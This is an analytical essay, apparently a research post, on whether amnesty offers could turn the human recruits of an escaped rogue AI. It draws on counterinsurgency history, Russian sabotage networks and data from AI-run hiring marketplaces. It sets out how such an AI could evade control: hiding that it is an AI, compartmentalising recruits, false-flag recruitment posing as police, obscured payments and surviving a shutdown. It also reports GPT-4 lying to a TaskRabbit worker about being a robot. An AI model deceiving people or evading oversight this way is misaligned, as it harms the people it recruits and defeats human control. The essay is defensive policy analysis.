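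Governments would also find it easier to publicise the offer. The British dropped over a hundred million leaflets on Malaya in 1956 and could only hope that guerrillas would pick them up before their officers burned them. If recruits find work through an online marketplace, the marketplace could show every worker the terms of the amnesty (a promise not to punish a whole class of people for past acts) and a number to call. A prepared offer might also work quickly. South Vietnam's Chieu Hoi programme brought in 4,656 people in its first three months, probably because many had been waiting for some assurance of decent treatment from the government. That speed would help if the AI needs people for only a year or two, although a government that began designing its programme after the AI had escaped would lose much of that time. Chieu Hoi was still short of trained staff a year and a half after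 it opened.

Finally, an offer could slow an AI down even if hardly anyone accepted it. The guerrilla command in Malaya put men and effort into watching its own people because any of them might leave. An AI that took the risk seriously would have to test its recruits, pay them more and keep them apart from one another. It might divide a job among five strangers who each know only their own part, even though one trusted person could do it all in an afternoon, and accept that some of the work would be lost.

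## The case that they could not, or that it would gain little

A sceptic can accept the record from Malaya, Vietnam and Italy and still think it has little bearing on people working for an AI. There are two separate claims in the pessimistic case. The first is that recruits wouldn't change sides, whatever a government offered them. The second is that it would hardly matter if they did, because they might have nothing useful to tell the government. Either claim, if true, would make a defection programme not worth running.

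### Why recruits might not come forward

People who take jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, may find it harder to recognise that an offer to defect is meant for them than a guerrilla reading a leaflet did. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early jobs there that include picking up packages and, for $5, photographing things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". Software assigns the work and pays for it in cryptocurrency. These jobs look harmless, but a rogue AI that wanted pictures of an electricity substation could post a very similar advertisement. The person who took the job would have no reason to think that he was helping a rogue AI or that an amnesty for its helpers applied to him, so he might ignore the offer even if he felt no loyalty to the AI.

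He probably also works alone and knows only his handler, the person or system that instructs and pays him. He has no former comrade who could visit his family and persuade him to defect, as some Viet Cong had, and no accomplice who might go to the police before he does. If nobody else can identify him, the police's chance of learning about him in the earlier example is only 5%, instead of 43%.

The AI may be watching a courier who wants to talk. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an AI able to break into smartphones and other surveillance devices would have constant insight into what people were planning. The paper proposes secure communication channels for key decision-makers, but a courier doesn't have one, and might have to call the police on the same phone he gets his instructions on. Even if the AI can't see what he does, he may keep quiet because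 he can't be sure of that.

Recruits may also not believe the state's offer of amnesty. The first to consider it would have no earlier defectors to ask how the government had treated them. They might doubt that the offer came from the government, since an AI that can imitate an official's voice could announce a false amnesty to see who accepted it. If the AI seemed to be winning, they would also wonder whether the government would still be there next year to keep its promise.

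### How believable the promise has to be

The earlier comparison between staying and defecting shows why this last doubt could be more serious for a tasker than for a gangster. The example below compares an active mafia member with a tasker who has finished a job for a rogue AI and knows he broke the law by doing it. The figures are invented, and all gains and losses are in the same arbitrary unit.

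| | Mafia member | Guilty tasker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying (W) | 100 | 0 |
| Chance that the authorities catch him if he stays (a) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Punishment (P) | 400 | 100 |
| What the state offers (R) | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of retaliation (d) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss from retaliation (L) | 1,000 | – |

For the mafia member, staying is worth 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −100. If he thinks the state has a 90% chance of keeping its word (q = 0.9), defecting is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 400 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −95, which is slightly better than staying, so he talks. If he thinks the chance is only 80%, defecting is worth 40 − 80 − 100 = −140, so he stays.

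The tasker has already been paid, so staying silent gains him nothing more and carries only a small risk of arrest, which makes it worth −2. At q = 0.9, coming forward is worth 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, so he keeps quiet even though nobody is threatening him. A mafia member with the same trust in the state would talk, because he does better by coming forward once q is above about 0.89, while the tasker needs q to be above about 0.93.

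This is because the police would probably never have found him. If his chance of getting caught were 0.5 instead of 0.02, he would gain by coming forward at any q above about 0.48. Someone who is unlikely to be caught needs a more believable promise, because most of his danger comes from confessing. The government could lower his threshold to about 0.65 by raising the reward to 50, but this would also attract more false claimants like those who troubled the Vietnamese bounty. These calculations leave out the danger of the AI winning, which his confession would hardly change.

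A tasker who has broken no law has P = 0. The state has nothing to punish him for, so even a small reward would be enough if it made up for the trouble of making a statement. But he must first learn that the offer applies to him, and he must also know that he is innocent. He may be unsure of that if his country has made it a crime to assist a rogue AI in any way, as many do in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, and if he is unsure, he will reason as the guilty man does.

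### What they would be worth

These obstacles would not stop everyone. Suppose half of an AI's taskers find out whom they worked for, half of those can contact the police safely, and half of those believe the offer. One in eight would still come forward, which is a lot of people if the AI has hired thousands. So a pessimist must also argue that their help would be worth little.

Most recruits would know little. A man who carried a package across town can describe the package and two addresses, and the AI can choose addresses that it won't use again. Those who know more, such as the allies who own its property or the cultists who worship it, probably have stronger reasons to stay. If so, the recruits who are easiest to turn into informers would also be the least useful to a government, as was often true in Vietnam.

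An AI could also replace most of its recruits quickly. RentAHuman's founder says it had 10,000 users within 48 hours, so an AI that lost a courier could advertise the job again. Guerrillas lost morale when their comrades left, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be in a rogue AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that traditional defence planning focuses on human opponents, and that a powerful rogue AI would have different motivations and might be impossible to deter or threaten. They don't discuss informers. But while a mafia boss may panic or make peace when his lieutenants start talking, a government shouldn't count on an AI doing either.

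### An exercise in which the humans lost

An informer's tip usually leads investigators to one place, such as a flat with computers in it, but even a much wider shutdown could fail. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* (2026), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger recalls an exercise based on *AI 2027*, which he played in Washington about a year earlier with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that nobody could miss it. The players responded with an international shutdown, unplugging all the servers in the game, but they still failed.

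The players took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, they largely agreed that they had lost. They thought the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power again through hacking, social engineering (tricking people into giving it what it needs) or some method they would never think of.

If a few overlooked computers are enough to keep a rogue AI running, defenders need to find every copy, and one defector is unlikely to know about all of them. Suppose the AI has five hidden copies and each has an 80% chance of being given away. If those chances are independent, defenders have only a 33% chance of finding all five. With ten copies, the chance is 11%.

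Krueger's account also suggests a reply. A rogue AI that survives by social engineering needs people again, and any of them might talk. An informer in the first week might also have shortened the months of searching that gave the AI time to hide. Krueger mentions no informers or amnesty, so the players' defeat is no evidence that offering an amnesty would have failed. He also suggests that they may have lost because they had switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one.

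Exercises like this are good for exposing gaps in a plan. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) recommend games for policy problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. They ran one scenario four times at RAND. Participants played senior American officials who faced a huge cyberattack and learned a week later that rogue AI agents had caused it. They realised that they had no detailed plan for identifying compromised machines and shutting them down. The Washington exercise exposed a similar gap, since a shutdown that takes months gives an AI time to hide. A government could work on a faster shutdown without believing the rest of the scenario.

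But an exercise can't show how likely such a defeat is, because the players only judged that an AI would rebuild itself from a few computers. Many of the RAND participants likewise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that was because the agents in their scenario had already spread throughout the world's digital systems.

A game's results also depend heavily on who runs it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which facilitators decide the outcome of most of the players' moves. It warns that the results rely on the facilitators' background knowledge and that there have been few facilitators. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested the referee's influence more directly, in an exercise refereed by an AI. It found that changing how the AI judged moves, while keeping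 the dice rolls fixed, could overturn some of the exercise's published findings.

A person also has to play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes doing so in another *AI 2027* simulation, and says that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Games may therefore be too easy for the humans. On the other hand, once the players assume that the AI will think of something they can't, nothing that happens in the game can count as evidence that it would fail. AI Futures Project has run its own *AI 2027* exercise more than 30 times and reports that every run is different. So one group's defeat is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that informers would be useless.

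Krueger favours restraint in building more powerful AI and the story helps his case, but that is no reason to doubt his account of what happened in the room.

### Until machines can do the work

Recruits matter only until the AI can replace them with machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running if every human died, which would require operating mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI systems will probably be able to do this within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median guess is 50 years. He expects robots to be expensive to repair for a long time, and he suspects that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook.

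Lee and Cotra also discuss a halfway stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, although he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to do the tasks that millions of robots could not. Lee thinks it would take far more, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

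Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small number of coerced people or "willing defectors" become very important in takeover scenarios. She means people who desert humanity for the AIs, but the same reasoning applies to people who desert the AIs. An AI that depends on tens of millions of workers loses little when one leaves. If it depends on 500, each could do it real harm by leaving, but once it needs no workers, it no longer has this weakness. So a defector's labour might be most valuable to the AI only briefly and at a late stage, when the AI may already be very strong.

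An AI could stop needing recruits well before it could survive without people. Most of those tens of millions are people like miners and electricians, who would keep the power on by doing their ordinary jobs, without being recruited. The AI needs recruits mainly for work it has to hide, and a modest number of robots might take that over. It might not have to build them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI could hack the humanoid robots that technology companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes.

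How soon robots could replace the rest is very uncertain. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers first, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. Robots that build more robots would come next. Their number might initially double in about a year, and Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate itself would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* similarly estimates that the output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year.

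If an AI starts with 10,000 capable robots and needs ten million, their number must double about ten times, which takes ten years at a steady one doubling a year. If the growth rate itself doubles after every three doublings, it takes a little under five and a half years. Either timeline would leave time for a defection programme to work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, expects a robot economy to arrive much sooner. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his views, superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and build one within months, for example by converting car factories. If he is right, a programme that took as long to get going as *Chieu Hoi*, which needed more than a year and a half, would be ready only after the AI had stopped needing most of the people the programme was meant to win over.

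Optimists and pessimists disagree on four questions. The first is whether recruits would find out that they were working for a rogue AI while they could still do something about it. The second is how much investigators could learn from someone who had done only a small piece of the work. The third is whether the AI could watch its recruits closely enough to catch and punish those who talk, which optimists doubt. The fourth is whether a government could offer amnesty and protection in a way that recruits would believe.

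## Whether recruits would know whom they serve

The man in the earlier example who photographs an electricity substation may not know that an AI posted the job. He may know that but assume the AI belongs to an ordinary company. He may also have no idea what the photograph is for. Anyone who wants him to come forward has to correct whichever mistake he is making. There is now some data from a real marketplace on whether workers can tell that an AI is hiring them. The closest evidence on whether they can tell whose purpose they are serving comes from people who took online jobs from Russian intelligence.

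### What workers can see on RentAHuman

On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman opened, the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs it was showing to the public. Their paper, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), reports a median price of $25 per worker. The site's server gives each account an identifier that shows whether the poster connected through a web browser, a key that lets software post jobs directly, or the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to outside services. The last two routes, which Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic, accounted for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

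That figure doesn't show how many jobs came from an AI acting by itself. A person can write a short script that posts jobs with a key, or may be approving everything an agent does. An agent can also operate a web browser and look like a human customer, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting. Some of the postings were very probably automatic. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another poster told workers to submit their results to a web address that works only on the poster's own computer, which looks like software copying out its own settings.

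Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person, an AI agent or some other automated system was employing them. The site's field for poster type read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through programmatic routes. One account with 20 jobs went by "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times.

Workers could learn little from the jobs themselves either. Seven postings asked workers to telephone an institution, such as a public library, and report its opening hours. Another asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar class both as reconnaissance. That seems a stretch for the soft drink errand, but a worker could not have told whether it was a prank or a test of whether a stranger would turn up on command.

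RentAHuman's home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 in February, and invites customers to give their AI a body. Its labelling of requesters has improved a little. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 job listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 labelled the requester as human and 72 as an agent or bot, a label that no posting carried in February. But the labels come from users or the platform, the 72 listings appeared under only 20 names, and YeckehZaare warns that a label doesn't establish who designed or controlled a task. In 31% of the listings, the requester asked workers to prove their own identity.

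The market for this kind of work is also smaller than the number of profiles suggests. Built In cites a co-founder as saying that people had completed about 5,500 jobs by March. Two rival sites were nearly empty when YeckehZaare checked them again in August.

Workers can also make the opposite mistake and believe they are serving an AI when they are serving a person. Built In recounts that a *Wired* reporter who tried the site found the founders of AI companies closely directing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their businesses. Futurism describes the "human handlers" of one much-publicised agent and compares the site to a platform for marketing stunts. A government that asked the public to report AI employers would receive a great many reports of bots that people were directing.

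### Agents that did not say what they were

In a few documented cases, an AI agent has hired someone without mentioning that it was an AI. The clearest come from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what they do. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's own account, describes how its office agent, Bengt, hired a man called Vadim to assemble a gym. Bengt telephoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching him.

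When the company called Vadim afterwards, he had already worked out that Bengt was an AI, because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints.

Andon Labs later let another agent, Luna, run a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and offered several of them jobs. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". RetailWire quotes Luna's explanation that mentioning an AI manager in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants".

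Luna may well have been right. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that about a quarter fewer took part when told that an AI would match them with employers than when told that people would do it or told nothing. Working for an AI is a bigger step than letting one sort applications, so disclosing that the boss is an AI might deter more people, though the experiment didn't test this.

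An AI has also lied about what it was when asked. During testing in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers helped the model whenever it got stuck on something fairly trivial, so it did not hire the worker unaided.

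Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reported in March that other agents were posting jobs for clients on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers, without much success. The chief executive blamed the agents' poor understanding of the work they were trying to delegate, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Agents Are Posting Job Ads on Upwork* (2026). Luna had filled its vacancies by late April, so these agents' difficulties are weak evidence that a more capable AI would fail to hire people.

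None of these agents was rogue. They didn't say they were AIs because nobody had told them to, or because staying silent helped with recruitment. A rogue AI would have a far stronger motive to hide what it was, so the pessimists are probably right that many taskers wouldn't know they were working for a machine.

Vadim's reaction weakens the hope that recruits would defect more than his employer's silence does. He found out that his boss, Bengt, was an AI, and it made no difference to him. He had no obvious reason to mind, since Bengt belonged to a company that wanted a gym. As more firms let agents do their hiring, being hired by an AI will seem about as ordinary as applying through a website. A recruit would need to learn that this particular AI had escaped from its owners, and he couldn't learn that from a synthetic voice or an accurate label. Even a proper contract might not reveal it.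 Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, and a rogue AI with a human ally could put a company's name on the contract just as easily.

### Saboteurs who do not know their employer

Some of the disposable agents whom Russian intelligence hires online for attacks in Europe seem to know as little about their employer as a tasker on RentAHuman does. In *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, a source in a German security agency said that such low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. The source attributed this to long chains of middlemen, which also make it hard for the authorities to work out who was behind a recruitment.

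This second difficulty matters a great deal for a defection programme, because police who don't know who ordered a fire can't tell the man who lit it whom he was working for. They would have the same problem with a rogue AI that nobody had yet detected, or one whose jobs looked like the work of an ordinary gang.

The reporters also went undercover as Valeri Ivanov, an invented 26-year-old Estonian, and answered an advertisement for an account called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"). Ivanov first selected his language and country from automatic menus. After that he was mostly dealing with a person, who wanted proof of his identity, asked about his military experience and soon suggested burning military vehicles. Officials from four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled cases they had dealt with. Anyone in Ivanov's position would have struggled to tell where the software stopped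 and the recruiter began, and an AI running the whole conversation might not have seemed out of place.

But Ivanov could have guessed which side he was joining, because the advertisement appeared on a pro-Russian channel with 550,000 subscribers and invited Europeans to join the fight against Ukraine's allies. He also knew the work was criminal. Estonia's security service says that most of the collaborators it sees have criminal records or live in poverty, and that they do it for money. The German source's remark therefore applies best to people who know they are doing wrong but don't know for whom. A government could reach such people with an offer that doesn't mention the employer, such as "If a stranger has paid you online to set fire to something, call this number." That offer would cover people working for a state, a gang or an AI.

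### Recruits who think they work for the defenders

False-flag recruitment, in which a recruiter pretends to represent somebody else, often the recruit's own side, creates a worse kind of confusion and has become common in Ukraine. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* (2026) reports that the agency and the police had uncovered dozens of attempts by Russian intelligence that year to recruit Ukrainians by posing as Ukrainian officers.

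According to the agency, a typical approach begins with a call or message from someone posing as an officer. The impostor sends a summons for questioning, with a senior official's forged signature, and accuses the victim of something like buying medicine from a Russian website. He then offers to have the case dropped in return for a favour, such as watching someone, carrying a parcel, buying chemicals, or setting fire to an army vehicle. The victim may believe throughout that he is obeying his own country's security service.

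The agency is a party to the war and has a strong reason to publicise Russian trickery, but it has less reason to invent a trick that makes the public suspicious of its own officers. It doesn't say how many people carried out the tasks.

A rogue AI could easily copy the method. It could pose as a police unit hunting for rogue AIs and ask volunteers to photograph buildings where one might be hiding its servers. The volunteers would be scouting for the AI while believing they were working against it. They would ignore a public appeal for the AI's helpers to defect, because they would think they were on the side making it. If a real police officer called them, they might think he was the impostor, particularly if their handler had warned them to expect one.

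On the other hand, these recruits would need the least persuading to defect once they learned the truth. A paid helper has to give up his income and a believer has to give up his cause, but someone deceived by a false flag already wants the defenders to win. Fear of prosecution may still keep him quiet if he has already committed a crime, such as burning an army lorry.

### Whether ignorance rules out defection

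Strictly, it does, but defenders mostly want an unwitting recruit to stop and tell them what he did, and he can do both as soon as someone explains the situation. He may be more willing than a knowing helper, because he hasn't already decided that the money was worth it. He may also feel cheated, though that is a guess about human nature. Vadim's good humour counts slightly against it, but he had only assembled some gym equipment, and a courier who learned that his parcels had contained the ingredients of a virus would presumably be more upset.

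Russia's security service, the FSB, has produced some figures on what people do when an anonymous employer reveals what the work is. In November 2025 an anti-terrorism group in the Urals, supported by the FSB's regional branch, advertised "easy money" on Telegram. Meduza's *The FSB ran ads offering Russians quick cash to commit sabotage* reports the results that an FSB spokeswoman gave to a local broadcaster. About 28,000 people saw the advertisements, and 176 of them opened a chat with an automated account and pressed "start".

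The account then told them that the income would come "not entirely by legal means", and 40 people left. It offered the others courier work for about $600 to $750, or sabotage for up to $37,000, and another 56 left. A further 70 dropped out at points that the spokeswoman didn't specify. Ten stayed to the end, and the organisers passed their details to the police.

At least 96 of the 176 (55%) left just after learning something unwelcome about the job. These people had answered an anonymous promise of easy money, and the general public might be more easily put off.

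This is weak evidence. No comparison group received an ordinary job offer, and many people who press "start" on anything leave within minutes. Some of the 176 may have suspected a trap. The FSB benefits from the story, since the many who left make Russians look loyal and the ten who stayed make the threat look real. The timing is also in doubt, because the spokeswoman spoke of a few hours, whereas the group that ran the experiment said the advertisements had circulated for a week.

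The people who left had also done nothing yet. They had no fee to return and no crime to confess, so they could leave with a tap on the screen. A tasker who learns the truth after his third delivery may have both, so leaving could be harder for him. Defenders would also need people to report the advertisement to the police, and Meduza's account mentions nobody who did more than quit.

Something similar happened on RentAHuman, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered. A worker took a job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic, then learned that he had to post about it on social media to get paid. He decided the job was a marketing ploy and didn't finish it. If this is typical, telling an AI's recruits the truth will lead some of them to quit, but it will bring in information only if the message also gives them a reason to report and an easy way to do it.

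### What it would take to tell them

Somebody first has to find the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on their 303 postings, checking for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, and contact through outside messaging apps. The rules flagged 52 postings, and only one was a false alarm. But the six types of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar describe add up to only about 35 postings, which doesn't fit well with 51 correct flags. Rules designed to catch crude fraud would also miss a job as harmless-looking as the substation photograph.

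Jobs posted by a rogue AI would be harder to identify because they are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 jobs, 50 of them posted by a rogue AI (these numbers are invented). A very good filter catches 40 of those and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, or about 100 jobs. Roughly 100 of the 140 warnings then go to people who are working for somebody harmless. After a few rounds of this, workers would learn to ignore the warnings, including the true ones.

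The search gets much easier once investigators have found one account that the AI controls. Changing the display name doesn't change the account's identifier, which is how Mehta and Deshkumar could tie 20 jobs to a poster with three names. The 99 programmatic postings in their sample came from 28 accounts, an average of about 3.5 jobs each. A marketplace that learned of one bad account could go through its records and write to everyone who had worked for it. To prevent this, the AI would have to open a new account for every job, and each would start with no history to reassure workers.

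This is also why early reports from the public could be useful even when they contain very little information. Someone who says only "this job seemed odd" may lead investigators to the account, and through it to other workers who know more.

Reaching those workers should be fairly easy if they found the job on a marketplace, which has their contact details and holds their pay until the job is finished. It would be harder if the AI had moved the conversation elsewhere. Eighteen of the 303 postings matched the rule for payment or contact outside the site, typically through WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat. Many workers would have finished before any warning arrived, because a job like photographing a building takes an hour. It would be too late for them to quit, but they could still say what they had photographed and where they had sent the photos.

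The worker then has to believe the message. Mentioning details that only the marketplace should know, such as the date of the job and the fee, would help but would not prove that the message was genuine. Impostors in Ukraine obtain personal data from the customer databases of online shops, and an AI would know every detail of a job it had posted itself. The Security Service of Ukraine offers a simpler test by telling people that it never sends official documents or sets tasks through messaging apps, so anyone who does so in its name is a fraud. A government could adopt the same kind of rule for recruits, with warnings that ask them only to look up a published number and call it. People would need to know the rule long before the first warning went out. Even then, recruits might not trust the terms on offer.

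### Making AI employers identify themselves

Several people have proposed requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AIs when they hire someone. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label agents accurately, show workers whether a job was posted through a browser or programmatically, and add warnings to risky kinds of tasks. Andon Labs has said that next time it will make Bengt disclose that it is an AI and that it has a camera. It has also called for principles for AI employers.

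Legislators have begun to address the subject indirectly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one authorised to act for a user in a transparent way, according to another article in Fortune (2026). The article is about agents that shop for people rather than employ them. A rogue AI would fall outside the definition because nobody has authorised it.

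One objection is that a rogue AI would ignore any such rule and lie, as GPT-4 did. A rule that relies on the agent's honesty is useless against the dishonest agents that matter here, and it would put honest agents at a disadvantage if a quarter of their applicants withdrew.

A label is harder to get round if the marketplace attaches it, because the marketplace can already tell which route a posting came through, and the poster can't change that by typing "human" into a box. If every programmatic posting carried an accurate label and the name of a person or company that the site had checked, a job without such a name would stand out to workers and investigators.

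Even then, workers would learn from an accurate label on each job who was responsible for the agent, but not what it was doing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site, gives the example of an agent told to find out someone's daily routine. The agent asks one worker to report what time a person leaves a building, another to photograph a different address, and a third to note which car is parked at another address at night.

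A rogue AI could still avoid the checks. It could operate a browser as if it were a person, but if the site required identity papers from everyone who posts a job, the AI would have to forge or steal some, or pay somebody to post under his own name. Defenders would benefit most if it paid somebody. The workers he hired would still not know whom they served, but he would have seen every job posted through his account and would probably have begun to wonder who was paying him.

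## What a piecemeal worker could give away

When Tommaso Buscetta testified against the Sicilian Mafia, he could name the men above him and explain crimes that went back years. A tasker who tells the police everything he knows may have only one chat log, one payment and one address to offer. Pessimists think a government would gain almost nothing from him. Optimists reply that investigators can combine such details from many taskers, and that people hired for small jobs often know more than their employer intended.

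Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is the closest thing to a test. Russian intelligence hired people online, and police have caught enough of them for researchers to look for patterns.

### What Russia's recruits could tell

In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and other disruption on Russia's behalf between 2022 and 2025, comparing them statistically and mapping who dealt with whom. The networks were very hierarchical, and each participant knew only their own part. Intelligence officers seem to have worked through handlers and middlemen, so an arsonist could usually have identified at most the person just above him. An AI would probably organise its recruits in the same way.

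But more than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in more than one country. Someone who has done three jobs can describe three targets and three payments, and perhaps more than one handler. Russian officers were also careless at times, which exposed direct links between agents and the intelligence services. *Russia's low-level agents* concludes that this makes it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance.

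The recorded share of repeat agents is probably too high, because researchers can study only identified agents. If each job carries a 10% risk of arrest, someone who does five jobs has a 41% chance of getting caught, about four times the risk for someone who does one. People who set a single fire and disappeared are mostly missing from the data.

Still, recruits are reused enough that some specialists dislike the term "disposable agent". Schuurman used it in the title of a December 2025 draft but had switched to "low-level agent" by publication. The Moscow Times' opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Soviet services gave untrained recruits easy assignments in the hope of promoting those who did well, and that Russia still does this.

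One of its examples shows how a minor recruit can become a valuable informer. After the Second World War, Soviet intelligence recruited Japanese prisoners of war and sent them home. American counter-intelligence officers interviewed returning prisoners and turned some of them against the Soviets. One of these, Mitsuhashi Masao, at first reported to his Soviet employers only by radio. When they came to believe he was productive, they assigned him to a KGB officer, Yuriy Rastvorov, who met him in person. A rogue AI might similarly give a reliable courier the keys to a building, though it would have no officer to introduce. If the courier had already gone to the police and stayed in his job at their request, he could then tell them much more.

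Recruits also tend to know one another. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, records Russian-sponsored attacks and plots in Europe. Its report *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 172 perpetrators, about 90% of whom acted with at least one other person. Some Ukrainian refugees also knew their recruiter, an acquaintance from before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. An AI has no old acquaintances and could keep its recruits apart, but they might still bring friends along.

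But their groups are usually small. According to *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the agency exposed 36 Russian agent networks in 2025, with 152 members in total. That is about four people per network, and the networks included spies as well as saboteurs. A member who named everyone he knew would have given the SBU few names outside his own group.

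Victor Gherus, a 26-year-old Moldovan, had even less to offer. In April 2025 he set fire to a cabinet of signalling equipment at a railway station in central Ukraine. In Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance*, he says he hadn't known what the cabinet was for. He says he realised the job had something to do with the war only when his handler told him to film the fire with a sheet of paper reading "Ukraine Against". The handler called himself Denis Stanciu on Telegram. He sent $200 in cryptocurrency for travel and promised another $100 for the work.

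Police caught Gherus and his friend Iurie Lupu, who had brought him into the job, within 48 hours. Each got ten years in prison. As a convicted man, Gherus has reason to play down what he understood, so his claim of innocence deserves some doubt. But the SBU had intercepted Gherus's messages with Stanciu, and investigators still couldn't identify Stanciu. Even a full confession would probably have added little to the alias, the wallet and Lupu's name, which were already in the chat.

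Hans-Jakob Schindler, who heads the Counter Extremism Project, told Euronews (2025) that people hired for a single purpose have little understanding of the Russian intelligence structures in Europe. They can describe their own job, and that might be more useful to a defender looking for a rogue AI than it is in Russia's case. European governments already know where Russian military intelligence has its headquarters but lack proof that it ordered a particular fire. Investigators looking for an AI would want to know where it keeps its machines and how it pays for them, and a courier might have been to the street where the machines are kept.

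### What the payments show

*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, examines how Russia pays its saboteurs. It draws on a workshop in Warsaw with police, academics and investigative journalists, and on interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. Workshop participants spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check most of the cases, but some of the participants work on them.

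Handlers have offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera and as much as $10,000 for a murder. They often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in western Europe. Several saboteurs received nothing, and an 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car instead of the promised €10,000. Cheated recruits have a grievance, which was one of the conditions that helped past defection programmes. An AI with enough money could avoid creating that grievance by paying on time.

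A recruit who knows nothing about his employer can also help investigators by showing them which cryptocurrency wallet paid him. Wallets are the numbered accounts that hold the money, and most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every transfer between them, so investigators can look up the wallet's other payments. In a case that one participant attributed to Russian military intelligence, three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Analysts traced all three payments to the same wallet, which probably belonged to a broker in Ukraine who exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. RUSI suggests that police who knew of such a wallet early enough could spot new saboteurs as they were paid.

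The police seldom learn of a handler's wallet early enough, because they typically identify it only after arresting somebody. This is a strong reason to want recruits to come forward. A recruit who did so after his first payment could identify the wallet for the police before anyone set a fire.

Investigators can't always trace a payment to its source. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager whom a handler hired in 2024 for reconnaissance in Poland, received about $600 in Bitcoin. It came from a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computers to earn new coins, so analysts couldn't tell which of them had supplied it. In both cases, the Russians didn't bother with services that mix many people's coins to hide where they came from. RUSI says this is because they care more about speed than about protecting their agents. An AI could take much more care over each payment with almost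 no extra labour, so investigators shouldn't expect its finances to be as easy to follow as these were.

### Replacing the people who are lost

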